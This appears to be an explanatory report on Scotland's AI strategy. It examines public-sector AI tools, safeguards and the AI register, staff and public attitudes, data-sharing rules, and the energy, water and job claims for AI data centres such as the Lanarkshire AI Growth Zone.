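The software is much less advanced. In early 2025 the researchers planned to have a prototype that year and a wider rollout to opticians in 2026, according to Neowin's *Tech due in 2026 uses AI to detect dementia early*. But in an April newsletter, SCONe (2026) described the team as still developing the tool, after a January workshop on how opticians and others might use it. SCONe's summary of its work reports "strong results" for macular degeneration, an eye disease, but none for dementia.

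The benefits can't be estimated reliably until the researchers publish those results. Edinburgh Innovations' *Detecting dementia through routine eye tests* says earlier diagnosis could save the NHS more than £37 million a year. That depends on how many cases the tool finds and how many healthy people it sends for tests, who could spend months fearing they have dementia.

The tool might also work better for some people than others. SCONe's *News and Updates* (2026) describes an earlier version of the dataset, in which 30% of people lived in the least deprived areas, compared with 16% of the over-60s in Scotland. The researchers will need to check the tool's accuracy separately for people from poorer areas.

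### Urgent energy complaints

Outside health, the strategy's main example comes from the Extra Help Unit, a service run by Citizens Advice Scotland for vulnerable people with energy problems. A household might contact it when its prepayment meter has run out and someone at home depends on medical equipment. The unit handled 35,000 cases in 2024, and about 70% needed urgent intervention.

HelpFirst, a start-up, built the AI tool that the unit has used since October 2024. Government Transformation's *CivTech winners on empowering caseworkers with GenAI* explains that the tool reads case notes, picks out signs of risk and shows them on a dashboard. It alerts caseworkers to immediate dangers, and they decide what to do.

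About 24,500 cases a year are urgent (70% of 35,000), or more than 90 every working day, so ranking them is useful because an "urgent" label alone would not tell a caseworker where to start. But these figures measure demand, and the tool was running for at most three months of 2024. The service also covers the whole UK, according to Citizens Advice Scotland's *How technology is helping to support people in the most vulnerable situations*, so many cases presumably came from outside Scotland.

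The Scottish Government credits the tool with "measurable benefits", including faster escalation of high-risk cases, but gives no measurements. The only new percentage it reports, that 75% of referrals involve people with health conditions, describes the clients rather than the tool's performance. The most important missing figure is how many dangerous cases the tool fails to flag. The unit could estimate this by having experienced caseworkers read a random sample of notes without seeing the alerts, then comparing their judgements with the tool's.

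### AI inside the Scottish Government

ScotRedact finds personal information in documents so officials can black it out faster, for instance before releasing papers under freedom of information law. Lochhead told MSPs that the tool was in use across the Scottish Government and that "a person always makes the final decision".

The final check matters because the government could expose someone's private details if ScotRedact misses a name, and officials could hide information that the public has a right to see if it marks too much. An official who trusts the software may also stop looking closely for what it missed. Lochhead's letter shows that officials use ScotRedact, but he gave no figures for errors or time saved, so readers can't judge from it how well the software works.

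The team responsible for ScotRedact began in 2021 as the Automation Centre of Excellence. Someone later asked, under freedom of information law, what the centre had cost and what it was worth. The Scottish Government's *Costs for the Automation Centre of Excellence* puts the cost at about £4 million and states that the centre had no "independent value" because it was a core part of government. A fair answer about its worth would have included an estimate of the staff time saved.

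Scottish officials have also tested Consult, a UK Government tool that sorts public consultation responses. The UK department behind it said they were "pleasantly surprised", according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). The department still wanted to evaluate the tool's accuracy and efficiency further before a wider rollout. Lochhead referred MSPs to the Scottish AI Register for a fuller list of what public bodies use.

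### The promised innovation programme

One of the strategy's ten key actions is a programme to bring outside AI expertise into public services, due to start by the end of March 2027. The strategy does not say which services will take part, how much money they will get or how the government will choose projects. It is unclear whether the programme had started by early December 2026.

Scotland already has a scheme of this kind, CivTech, which produced the HelpFirst tool. A public body sets out a problem, companies compete to solve it, and the winner develops the product with the people who will use it. HelpFirst's founder competed with 19 organisations for the energy challenge.

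CivTech is a good way to get from a problem to a working tool, so the new programme would add most by supporting tools after that stage. It could pay for an independent evaluation of each promising tool and for a second public body to try it. If it only funds more pilots, Scotland will find it just as hard to spread them to other public bodies.

### Why do pilots fail to spread?

MSPs asked for successful pilots to be scaled up and for the strategy to include case studies of "proven successes". Lochhead pointed to the strategy's healthcare examples, few of which fit that description. He added that one of the existing plans he had referred MSPs to has a commitment on piloting AI in public services, which is a strange answer to a request to move beyond pilots.

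Lochhead gave a more useful reply on buying AI, saying that the Centre of Excellence is leading work on a national procurement framework, which should make it easier for public bodies to buy AI on consistent terms. Without one, a council that wants a tool its neighbour already uses may have to repeat most of the legal and technical checks. MSPs also suggested a national forum for sharing best practice, and he referred them to an existing data network and a planned working group.

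Better purchasing would solve only part of the problem, because a tool that works in one place may need a lot of adjustment in another. *Adoption, orchestration, and deployment of artificial intelligence within the National Health Service* describes an earlier test of Mia on more than 80,000 sets of mammograms from Grampian, in which Mia's performance changed after updates to software that affected the images. The team therefore paused changes to the X-ray machines during GEMINI, but a permanent service could not do that for years. Kheiron had also recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but time and governance constraints prevented this.

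Each new hospital would have to connect Mia to its own computers, choose a setting and keep checking the results. These costs come early and in cash, while much of the benefit is saved staff time. If radiologists use that time to clear a backlog, patients benefit, but the health board still has to find the money for the software.

SPARRA has spread more easily because Public Health Scotland calculates the scores centrally from national records, so GPs do not have to install or calibrate a model. Even so, the researchers could not take the trained SPARRAv4 model out of the secure system where they built it, because it might have revealed information about patients. The data processing, training and checks all had to be redone elsewhere.

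One obstacle for NeurEYE is the way opticians store their images. SCONe's staff visited 43 practices, about 6.5% of Scotland's total, to extract images from systems that were not linked to patient lists. They have paused collection to concentrate on research results while they look for more money, though the dementia work is still funded. The Scottish Government is exploring whether it could change the contract for NHS eye care so that opticians' images are kept for research. Health is devolved, so ministers could pursue this without waiting for Westminster, and it could bring in far more images than visiting more practices.

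The use of AI in breast screening should spread slowly. Screening mostly involves healthy women, and the 11 extra cancers found at one centre are not enough to justify a nationwide change before there are results from larger trials. ScotRedact carries less risk and is already widely used, so the government could measure its errors now and publish the results for other public bodies considering it.

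## What safeguards and data rules apply when public services use AI?

Data protection, equality and human rights law apply to every Scottish public body that uses AI, but the UK has no law specifically about AI. The Scottish Government has added a public register of AI systems and guidance for staff, and has promised two frameworks. Ministers can tell their own departments and agencies to follow these measures, but they have no general power to require the same of councils, which run schools and social work.

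### How a public body is supposed to adopt AI

In August 2026, the Scottish Government published AI guidance for the whole public sector in its online service manual. *New Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance available for Scottish public sector* (Fairless, 2026) described the guidance as a first instalment that officials will add to as technology and policy change.

Suppose a council gets thousands of reports of damp from its tenants and wants AI to pick out the urgent ones. The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* says staff should start with the problem and ask whether something simpler would solve it. If tenants are waiting because the council has too few surveyors, ranking the reports won't shorten the queue. Staff should also check the Scottish AI Register, in case another public body already has a similar system. If they decide to buy one, the Scottish Government's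 *Procure AI products and services* advises them to find out who will be accountable for decisions and whether the supplier can explain how it tested the system.

The council would also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of how the system could harm the people whose data it uses and how to reduce that risk. UK law requires one when the risk is likely to be high. The Scottish Government requires its own staff to have one for any activity involving personal data, and they must not go ahead if they can't reduce the risks enough.

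People remain responsible for the system's decisions once it is running. Under the Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI*, staff should be able to understand, challenge and override what it produces. If the system gave a low priority to a family with a newborn baby, a housing officer should be able to notice and raise the family's priority.

The principles also tell staff not to rely on AI "where decisions cannot be explained or properly reviewed". A workable reading is that officials must be able to justify each decision with their own reasons, whatever the software suggested. A stricter reading would rule out using chatbots for any decision, because nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, but the principles require staff to understand how a system produces its outputs only "where possible".

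The safeguards differ in how far they have got and whom they bind:

| Safeguard | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection, equality and human rights law | In force | All public bodies |
| Scottish AI Register | Open since March 2023 | Scottish Government and its core agencies, on ministers' instructions |
| Public sector AI guidance | First part published in August 2026 | Advisory, though it refers to legal duties |
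| Ethical AI framework | Promised for 2026 | Advisory |
| Health and social care framework | Interim guidance issued in August 2026 | Advisory so far |
| Shared AI policy for councils | Draft | Each council decides |

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, enforces data protection law in Scotland, while the Scottish Information Commissioner covers freedom of information. Even officials can be unsure which rules apply. In the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), an official who was asked about the UK regulator's data protection checklist replied that Scotland comes under the Scottish Information Commissioner instead.

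The government's policy on personal data has also been unclear. In October 2025 it told a member of the public that staff must not use AI to process personal data, although a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant might lead it to loosen the rule (Scottish Government, 2026). But ScotRedact, the redaction tool in use across the government by March 2026, has to process personal data to work, so officials must have changed the policy or made an exception.

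### The two frameworks

The government promised an ethical AI framework in its Sustainable Digital Public Services Delivery Plan 2025–2028, published in November 2025. Lochhead described the framework to MSPs as a library of tools suited to the needs of different public bodies, due "by 2026". It would be more of a toolkit than a set of rules. The August guidance covers some of the same topics, but Fairless did not present it as the promised framework.

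The strategy commits the government to putting a separate framework for health and social care into effect by the end of March 2027. *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026) told health boards and councils on 17 August 2026 that the full version was still in development. McLaughlin is the chief executive of NHS Scotland, and Dickie and Wallace work for councils' national bodies. The three were discussing the framework with staff representatives before publishing it.

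Until then, they encourage every organisation to make a group with mixed expertise responsible for AI's risks and benefits. They also want managers to involve local trade unions as early as possible, which is more than the strategy asks of private employers. They say they do not see AI "on its own" as a way to reduce headcount.

The guidance is most urgent for AI scribes, which listen to a professional's conversation with a patient or client and draft the notes. Some GP practices and several councils' social work teams already use them. A mistake in the notes could affect someone's care years later, when nobody remembers the conversation. McLaughlin and colleagues say the organisation using a scribe is responsible for its lawful and secure use, whichever supplier it chooses. A scribe that does more than take notes might also count as a medical device, which would bring it under UK safety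 regulations.

Nearly all of this is advice. Ministers can direct health boards, so they could make the final framework compulsory in the NHS. Councils could choose whether to adopt it, unless the Scottish Parliament changed the law.

### Is the AI register mandatory?

The Scottish Government has given conflicting answers on whether public bodies must register their AI systems. In 2024, it announced in *Increasing AI transparency* that registration would become mandatory across the public sector in phases, starting with its own departments. More than a year later, its officials wrote in *Local Authority digital systems and use of artificial intelligence queries* (2025) that the register was "currently voluntary". By December 2025, officials were saying that ministers had "mandated" it. Lochhead told MSPs in March 2026 that it "remains mandated for the public sector", and the government now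 tells public bodies in *Record your AI system* that they "must" record relevant systems, even those they are only considering.

The Scottish AI Alliance (2026), the Scottish Government and Data Lab partnership that ran the 2021 strategy, describes the AI register as mandatory for the government and its core agencies, which is probably the most accurate description. Councils have no legal duty to report their use of AI, and officials cite the Verity House Agreement, under which ministers treat councils as equal partners, as a reason not to expect them to. The instruction to record systems includes no stated penalty for omitting one.

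In March 2026, three years after its launch, the register had more than 20 entries. Turner had reported 22, apparently from an earlier Alliance review, so the register seems to have grown very little since. The Scottish Government had spent about £334,000 on designing, building and running it by 2024, according to the government's *Scottish Artificial Intelligence (AI) register, National Strategy for Economic Transformation*. That is roughly £15,000 for each of 22 entries, before any later payments to Saidot, the Finnish company that maintains the register. The website had just over 8,000 visits in its first three years, or about seven a day.

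Nobody can calculate how many public bodies comply, because the government has no other central list to compare with the register. But many systems appear to be missing. Morning Star's *AI adopted more rapidly in Scottish councils* reports that Heriot-Watt University researchers found almost a third of Scotland's 32 councils, or about ten, piloting or using AI. Some of these councils probably have several systems. If the register's 20-odd entries covered everything, health boards, universities, the police and more than a hundred other public bodies would have very few systems between them.

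The government's reply to an information request in October 2025 is stronger evidence. Officials refused to list the AI tools the government was using or testing because compiling the information would cost more than £600, the legal limit for such requests. That limit covers 40 hours of work at £15 an hour, the maximum rate the rules allow for staff time. A complete register would have let officials answer the request, but they said the information was spread across departments and not held centrally.

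Some gaps may be deliberate. In their December reply, officials said the register covers AI that is still in development or that the government does not deliver centrally. By that account, a tool the government supplies to thousands of staff might not need an entry. Other gaps exist because officials didn't have the resources for a faster rollout and, as they said in July 2025, had concentrated on the government and its agencies.

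### What can a citizen learn from the register?

The Scottish Children's Reporter Administration (SCRA) decides whether children who are in trouble or at risk need a hearing, which can place them under supervision or in care. SCRA is exploring one AI tool to remove sensitive information from reports and another to help its staff prepare witness statements, according to its *New research report exploring AI in the Children’s Hearings System* (2026). SCRA directs readers to the register for details of both.

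A mother whose family is involved in a case might want to know about the witness statement tool. According to the Alliance, a register entry sets out what a system does, why the public body has it, what data it relies on and how bias might arise. It should also show her where people check the system's work and how she could challenge a decision. Entries include a contact point for questions, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Create a Public AI Register for Scotland*. The government offers this information because people are often less afraid of AI itself than of its use without their knowledge.

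The mother still couldn't learn from the register whether anyone had used the tool in her child's case, because its entries describe systems in general. She would have to ask SCRA, using her right to see the personal information it holds about her.

She would also want to know how often the tool makes mistakes. If a witness says "I think it was him" and the draft reads "it was him", the error could influence what happens to a child. The Alliance doesn't list measured error rates among the contents of an entry. She might not get them by asking either. In its October 2025 reply, the government refused on cost grounds to release evaluations, ethical reviews or risk assessments of its own AI systems.

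The register therefore helps people find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it, but it is much less useful for judging whether the system works well. Adding test results and the date of the last check to each entry would help, and would take little extra work where the public body has already done the testing.

### What councils plan to do

Lochhead told MSPs that councils would have comprehensive policies for developing AI together by 2028. The work falls largely to the Digital Office for Scottish Local Government, which councils share. Its action plan for 2026–28, published in October 2026, lists "embedding responsible and ethical AI" as a priority. *Embedding ethical and responsible AI part of new 'action plan'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the office will also raise awareness of AI among councils, give practical advice on adopting it faster and look for products that councils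 could buy together.

The Digital Office has drafted a shared AI policy. Moray Council's *FOI Request* (2026) shows that the council was working with the office on a Scotland-wide policy in February. Under the draft, each council should have a data ethics board or something similar to review, approve and monitor AI projects, and it should include members of the public "where possible".

An ethics board with the power to stop a project would be a stronger safeguard than an entry in a register, since it could act before any harm occurred. But each of the 32 councils would need a board with enough expertise to question a supplier, and the smallest councils might struggle to find members. Neighbouring councils could share a board. The Digital Office can recommend the policy but can't make councils adopt it.

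### What public servants think of AI

The news site FutureScot put 63 survey questions to 130 people who work in Scottish public services, including government agencies, councils, the NHS, the emergency services and education, along with some charity staff. In November, *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reported that 75% used AI tools approved by their employer, and 52% did so at least weekly. Nearly all of them used Copilot. On average, respondents rated their trust in AI at 4.5 out of 10, and only nine gave it eight or more.

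Low trust can be healthy in people whose job is to check AI's work. Almost nine in ten respondents worried about AI making things up, which is a good reason to read its output carefully. Some found that checking cancelled out the benefit of using AI. One specialist said they spent so long refining requests that they ended up doing the task themselves.

O'Sullivan describes the rules as full of grey areas, and almost three-quarters of respondents weren't confident that current regulation could manage AI responsibly. About one in five admitted to using unapproved AI tools for work. An education worker said that "everyone does stuff that hasn't been approved." A council manager said that staff largely followed the policy, but that some, including the manager, used ChatGPT or Claude for general research and wording because they worked better.

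Strict controls may be part of the cause. A Scottish Government employee complained that the network blocks most AI sites, so staff can't even read about the products, and called the approval process slow and painful. If approval takes months, some staff will use personal accounts instead, and their employer can't see what information they enter.

Clearer rules might not solve this. Among respondents who thought their employer's rules were clear, almost one in five still used unapproved tools, close to the share among all respondents. But the survey is too small to show that clarity makes no difference. Only about 27 of the 130 respondents used unapproved tools, and those who also thought the rules were clear must be fewer still.

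The survey is good evidence that these problems exist, but it can't reliably show how common they are. Even a random sample of 130 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points for results near 50%. Scotland's public sector employs roughly 600,000 people, and those willing to answer 63 questions about AI probably have stronger opinions about it than their colleagues.

### What the public thinks

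Workshops in Scotland suggest that people accept AI in public services more readily when it does routine work and a person makes the decisions. Researchers at the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration (SCRA) held 29 workshops with 163 people, including children aged 12 and over, parents, social workers, lawyers and SCRA staff. All the participants thought human relationships were crucial and that AI should not replace them. Many were uncomfortable with AI playing any part in high-stakes decisions about children, even with a person involved. The researchers recommended that children's hearings should never use AI to make decisions, and that any use for administration should first pass a thorough assessment of costs and benefits.

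In 2025 the Alliance held a People's Panel on health and care. McLaughlin and colleagues write that the Alliance's research found the most support for AI where it has a clear benefit, people know how services use their information, and humans properly oversee decisions. These exercises show why people hold their views, but participants had time to learn about AI and discuss it, so their opinions may differ from those of the wider public.

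Ministers promise a "human in the loop" for almost every system, but this may not be enough for some people. Many SCRA participants objected to AI's involvement in certain decisions, however good the checks. The government's principles do not list decisions that are off limits to AI. The strategy's promised review of AI rules in devolved areas could consider such a list.

The government has until the end of March 2027 to launch its nationwide engagement programme. The Alliance, which had much of the experience of running such exercises, ended its work in March 2026. Five months later, the guidance by McLaughlin and colleagues still relied on the Alliance for its public research.

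Steph Wright, the Alliance's head, and Jeremy Darot, the Scottish Government's head of AI and data science, wrote in the Alliance's final report that its work had moved from broad values towards adoption and economic potential. They called this a "reordering of priorities", not a rejection of ethics, and urged their successors to ask who growth is meant to benefit. The engagement programme would be a natural place to ask this, if people's answers can change the government's plans. Otherwise, because its goal is trust, it could easily become a publicity campaign.

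### Teaching people about AI

The strategy promises free access to AI learning for everyone, and its goal is for people of all ages and backgrounds to know how to engage with AI by 2031. The Alliance's free online course, Living with AI, is still far from reaching that many people. Turner reported that more than 1,500 learners had taken part and that 34% had completed it, against an industry average of 13%. If the 34% rate applies to the 1,500, about 500 people finished the course, in a country with some 4.5 million adults.

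The Alliance also reports that more than 17,000 people have access to the course through 17 public bodies and colleges, but some may not have opened it. An online course is least likely to reach people who rarely go online, a group the strategy is particularly meant to include.

Schools could reach far more people. The Alliance estimates that 120,000 children have benefited from its teaching pack on children's rights and AI. Education Scotland, the national schools agency, is revising the whole curriculum. MSPs asked the government to deal urgently with the shortage of computing teachers. In his reply, Lochhead discussed the curriculum and skills frameworks but did not mention the shortage.

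### Why are public records so fragmented?

Public bodies collect records for their own work, on computer systems chosen for it. One older person might appear in the records of a GP, a hospital, a council's social work team and a housing department, often under different reference numbers. Each organisation is legally responsible for the data it holds, so sharing data brings a manager risk, while the benefit usually goes to someone else. A cautious manager therefore has good reason to refuse a request.

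The Scottish Government can't simply order the systems to be joined up. It told a member of the public in July 2025 that councils don't have to keep a list of their software or report how many systems they use. Ministers therefore lack a full record of where the public data they want to connect is held. Their proposed joint leadership group with councils could start by compiling one.

Researchers who want to use Scottish health records usually apply to a panel that weighs a project's public benefit against the risk to privacy. If the panel approves, specialist staff link the records the researchers need, remove names and other direct identifiers, and put the data in a "safe haven", a secure computer system where researchers can analyse the records but can't take them away. Staff check the results before releasing them. Using data from other services may require a separate agreement with each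 organisation that holds it.

### What would data matchmaking change?

The matchmaking pilot is for "organisations" and is meant to support "data-driven innovation", so it seems to be open to companies as well as universities. The Scottish Government also wants Scottish AI companies to have safe access to public data by 2031. The pilot is due to launch by the end of March 2027, but the action plan doesn't name the datasets or specify who could apply.

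Suppose a start-up wants to use hospital admissions and social care records from several councils to predict which older people are likely to fall at home. At present it might spend months finding out who holds the records, whether they are complete and which form to fill in. A matchmaker who knew the answers could cut that to days. The start-up would still need a lawful reason to use the data, and any council could still refuse, so matchmaking alone would speed up the search for data much more than the decision to release it.

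The government argues that other countries are making access faster and that Scotland risks losing research and investment to them. There is also a good public interest argument for speed, because people are harmed if a tool that could have prevented falls arrives two years late. These people are harder to identify than the victims of a data leak, so officials may give them too little weight.

The main objection is that removing names doesn't always make people anonymous, especially in small communities. On an island of 100 people whose ages were spread evenly over 80 years, about half would be the only person of their sex born in their year. Anyone who knew the age of one of these people could find their diagnosis in a dataset that gave only sex, year of birth, island and medical condition.

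Safe havens largely protect records by keeping them inside, but AI makes that harder because models can memorise parts of their training data. For this reason, researchers couldn't remove the trained SPARRAv4 model, which predicts emergency admissions, from the secure system where they built it. A university can still publish its findings and leave the data behind, but a company will want to take its model out and sell it, and may have no product otherwise.

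The strategy addresses only part of the privacy risk. Its table of risks says AI systems "may misuse personal data", and the measure listed against this is alignment with Scotland's Cyber Resilience Framework. Better cyber security helps keep out hackers, but it does not stop a company with permission to use patients' data from using it for something they never expected.

### Who should profit from public data?

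The Scottish Government says the economic and social value created from public data should return to public services and the people of Scotland, but the action plan has no mechanism for this. Without one, the NHS could supply the records that make a product possible and then pay full price for it.

Public bodies could charge for access, take a share of revenue or negotiate a discount for the NHS. An upfront fee is simple, but it would put off the small Scottish companies that ministers want to help. A share of revenue costs a start-up nothing until it has sales, but it takes effort to monitor. A discount is probably the easiest to enforce because the NHS would see the price on every invoice. Whichever they choose, the contract should bind any future owner to it, because promising Scottish companies are often sold abroad.

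The terms also affect whether people will let companies use their records. In 2016 NHS England abandoned care.data, a scheme to pool GP records, after a long dispute over consent and commercial access. Scotland's matchmaking pilot could avoid some of that conflict by publishing every request, who made it, what they paid and what the public got in return.

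## Can Scotland host large AI data centres, and who would benefit?

Scotland could power a few large AI data centres, but probably not all that developers have proposed. The strategy highlights two big projects. One, in Lanarkshire, is under construction, and the other, in North Ayrshire, had stalled by July 2026. Opposition grew quickly after the May election. By early December, ministers had tightened the planning rules but had not yet published the guidance meant to define a "green" data centre.

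### Why developers are interested

Scotland's main attraction for data centres is wind. The Scottish Government reports that the country produced 38.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of renewable electricity in 2024, a record and 13.2% more than the year before. New renewable projects with a capacity of 26.4 gigawatts (GW) have planning permission or are awaiting it. Samson (2026), in *Will Scotland benefit from the AI data centre boom?*, points to the cold climate, which makes computers cheaper to cool, and to large areas of land away from the cities. The government also promotes Scotland's water and its national fibre network.

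Fibre matters most for "distributed compute", many smaller data centres spread around the country. The Scottish Government says these are quicker to build and promises to make them a major focus. It will start by finding out why there are so few. For the largest sites, it is preparing an offer to investors, called Scottish Green Compute. It is also exploring "Green AI-Ready" zones, which councils would designate near suitable infrastructure.

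Norway and Iceland have similar advantages. Both are cold and get much of their electricity from hydropower, which operators can increase when they need it. UK electricity is the most expensive in Europe, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?*.

### How much electricity would one data centre use?

Developers plan 500 megawatts (MW) of data centres in Lanarkshire. If these ran at full power all year, they would use:

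500 MW × 8,760 hours = 4,380,000 MWh = 4.38 TWh

Scotland uses roughly 30 TWh of electricity a year, including network losses. This one development would add about 15% to that at full power, or about 12% at 80% of full power.

The proposed data centres would need far more electricity than Scotland could supply. *Recognising Concerns Over Hyperscale Data Centre Plans* (Burgess, 2026), a motion by a Green MSP, puts their total at 6,000 MW or more. Running constantly, 6,000 MW of data centres would use 52.6 TWh a year, well above Scotland's renewable output in 2024. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland, a coalition of more than 70 organisations, says in *First Minister Pressed for Hyperscale Data Centre Moratorium* that the proposed centres would together need more electricity than the whole country uses now. That is right if developers build all of them and run them at more than about 57% of capacity.

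Developers are unlikely to build all the proposed data centres. Planning permission and a grid connection make land much more valuable, so developers have a reason to propose sites they may never build on. The 6,000 MW is best read as an upper limit, but even a third of it, running constantly, would raise Scotland's electricity consumption by more than half.

Campaigners often compare the proposals with Scotland's peak electricity demand, but their figures vary. The motion by Burgess puts the proposals at more than double the peak, while a motion passed by the governing Scottish National Party (SNP) puts 24 projects at one and a half times the peak. The two figures don't seem to be based on the same list of projects or the same peak.

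### Power over a year and power at a given hour

Scotland's renewable output in 2024 exceeded its consumption by about 8 TWh, which would be enough for almost two developments the size of Lanarkshire's if the power were available whenever they needed it. But data centres need a nearly constant supply and wind farms produce very little in still weather, so gas, nuclear power, imports or storage have to fill the gap. CETEx's *Submission to the UK government consultation* concludes that this mismatch makes some rise in emissions from data centres largely unavoidable in the short term.

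Scotland already exports most of its surplus electricity, mainly to England, where it replaces electricity from gas. If a data centre near Glasgow uses that power instead, a power station further south may have to burn more gas.

The exception is when it is very windy. The lines between Scotland and England can't carry all the power Scottish wind farms could produce, so the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, pays some wind farms to switch off. A data centre north of this bottleneck could use power that would otherwise go to waste. Callum MacIver of the UK Energy Research Centre told MSPs in September that adding demand quickly would generally make climate goals harder to meet by increasing fossil fuel use. But UKERC (2026) reports that he also thought putting data centres "in the most sensible places" could offset some of the harm.

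The same data centre could help the electricity system on windy days but add to emissions on calm ones. Its overall effect depends on where it is, whether it can use less power when the wind drops, and how much new wind power and storage comes with it. A developer who has spent heavily on AI chips will be reluctant to leave them idle on calm days.

### Getting connected to the grid

New developments in the UK wait eight to ten years for a grid connection, according to Prolific North. NESO is reforming the connection queue, and the Scottish Government welcomes the reform but does not control it.

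BeBeez (2026) reports that developers in the UK Government's AI Growth Zones get financial incentives and priority access to power. Priority access does not increase the grid's capacity, so where capacity is short, another project has to wait longer. That project could be a factory or housing development that would employ or house more people per megawatt.

### Water and waste heat

A data centre's water use depends mostly on how it cools its computers. Some centres evaporate water to carry the heat away. At a commonly used average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 500 MW site would evaporate about 20 million litres a day, more than 1% of what Scottish Water supplies to the whole country. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water and needs far less, but usually uses more electricity. Scotland's cool air reduces the extra electricity needed. DataVita, the Scottish company developing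 the Lanarkshire site, plans to use closed loops there.

Scottish Water is advising developers to choose closed-loop systems, reuse treated wastewater and build where there is enough water. This is only advice, and a dry summer in one river catchment could still cause trouble even though Scotland as a whole gets plenty of rain.

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. In theory, a 500 MW site would produce enough over a year to warm about 350,000 homes. But the heat is lukewarm, so a heat pump has to raise its temperature, and someone has to build pipes to nearby homes. Much of it would also arrive in summer. The government promises to match data centre sites with planned district heating networks by 2027. Reusing the heat could work well for a modest data centre beside a town, but a huge one in the countryside would produce far more than its neighbours could use.

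### Who decides?

Councils decide most planning applications for data centres. A developer can appeal to Scottish ministers if a council refuses permission or takes too long, and ministers can also take over an application. Ministers decide on onshore power stations above 50 MW, including wind farms, so a data centre with its own wind farm above that size would need their consent for the wind farm.

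Scottish ministers could stop a large data centre but couldn't guarantee power to one they wanted, because the UK Government chooses the AI Growth Zones and NESO manages the queue for grid connections.

Ministers have used their planning powers twice since the election. In August 2026 they told councils to notify them of every new data centre application within seven days of validating it, as Scottish Construction Now's *Ministers to be notified of new data centre applications within a week* reported. On 16 September they made an environmental impact assessment compulsory for new data centres above 50 MW. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) describes the assessment as a systematic study of a project's likely significant effects on the environment. Councils decide case by case whether smaller projects need one.

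The assessment gives a council better information but doesn't oblige it to refuse a harmful project. The 50 MW threshold is also fairly high. A data centre of that size running constantly would use about 1.5% of Scotland's electricity, and a developer could avoid the automatic requirement for an assessment by applying for 49 MW.

### The Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone

The UK Government announced Scotland's first AI Growth Zone in January 2026, on DataVita's site at Airdrie in North Lanarkshire. DataVita's partner is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing power for AI. Private investment of £8.2 billion is to pay for 500 MW of data centres and 1 GW of wind and solar power, connected directly to the site by private cables.

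The strategy also lists a £2.5 billion "CoreWeave and DataVita AI Facility" in Lanarkshire separately from the growth zone. The two probably overlap, since they involve the same companies and area, so their figures shouldn't be added together.

By August, the Scottish National Investment Bank had announced loans of about £300 million for the companies' first step, which is to expand DataVita's existing data centre, DV1, and build a new one, DV3.

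| | Whole growth zone, as announced | First two data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £8.2 billion of private investment | About £300 million in loans |
| Construction jobs | About 2,600 | About 600 |
| Permanent jobs | About 800 | About 100 |

BBC News' *Lanarkshire to become 'one of the world's most advanced AI sites'* reports that more than three-quarters of the full project's 3,400 jobs are in construction, including work on the renewables park. Those jobs will end when construction finishes. The other 800 are in research, engineering and running the data centres, according to WiredGov's *Lanarkshire announced as next AI Growth Zone* (2026), which also lists at least 50 apprenticeships.

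Even these totals are uncertain. AInauten's *‘It’s smoke and mirrors’*, a summary of a Guardian report, says the jobs figure relies on extrapolated industry assumptions and includes supply chains and wider regional effects. Stephen Flynn, the Scottish Government's economy secretary, nevertheless cited "more than 3,400 new jobs" in August. Dell Technologies is also moving its Scottish team to the area, but moving jobs within Scotland does not increase the Scottish total.

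If the project creates all 800 long-term jobs, it will have cost more than £10 million per job. Jobs are therefore a poor argument for data centres when the grid connection could go to an employer with more staff. The cost per job isn't a reason to reject private investment, since investors can choose how to spend their own money.

Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, answers doubts about the project by pointing to the building work. In August he said that "every megawatt is contracted" and that the first facility would be complete by the end of the year. This is a fair reply to doubts that anything will happen at Airdrie, but it covers two data centres, not the £8.2 billion campus.

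### Where will Lanarkshire's power come from?

When the UK Government announced the zone, it promised that on-site renewables would supply all the electricity, according to Prolific North's summary of a July Guardian investigation. The Guardian obtained internal correspondence in which officials and developers acknowledged an "issue" with "power provision". The UK Government then said the site would connect to the national grid.

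DataVita still plans 800 MW of wind and 400 MW of solar power. Onshore wind farms in Scotland typically produce around 30% of their maximum output over a year, and solar panels about 10%. At those rates, the plan would generate about 2.5 TWh a year, a little over half of what 500 MW of data centres would use at full power. On a calm night it would generate almost nothing. The site therefore needs the grid even if DataVita builds everything it has proposed, and the original promise was never realistic without an enormous amount of storage.

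The UK Government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* now says that renewables will meet the site's needs "overwhelmingly", thanks to Scotland's low-carbon energy mix. Any electricity user in Scotland could make the same claim. Relying on that mix is a much weaker promise than building new wind farms for the site, because a data centre that uses existing wind power leaves less for everyone else.

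### Who benefits in Lanarkshire?

CoreWeave has leased the full capacity of both data centres for 15 years. Its customers, which include many leading AI companies, will be the main users. A Scottish start-up could rent computing time from CoreWeave, but it could already rent from a data centre in Norway or Virginia. Neither government has announced a reserved share or a discount for Scottish firms. Unless that changes, the strategy's goal of supporting Scottish AI development with local compute depends mostly on companies choosing to set up nearby.

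The public carries much of the financial risk. The UK's National Wealth Fund has guaranteed £202 million of the bank lending, and the Scottish National Investment Bank has lent £35 million without a guarantee. Together, these make up nearly four-fifths of the package. If the project goes well, the public gets its loan back with interest and pays nothing on the guarantee, but taxpayers could lose a lot if CoreWeave stopped paying its rent. The £35 million loan also shows that the Scottish bank can put large sums into AI, though this money has gone into buildings rather than a growing Scottish AI company.

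The main promise to local people is a community fund of up to £543 million over 15 years, for skills, training, charities and help with living costs. The full amount would average £36 million a year, or roughly £100 for each resident of North Lanarkshire. Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland’s first AI growth zone* links the support to each megawatt that comes online, so if DataVita builds only a fifth of the planned capacity, residents should probably expect about a fifth of the money. According to AInauten, nobody is paying the money upfront, and in August the UK Government described the fund as "in the works".

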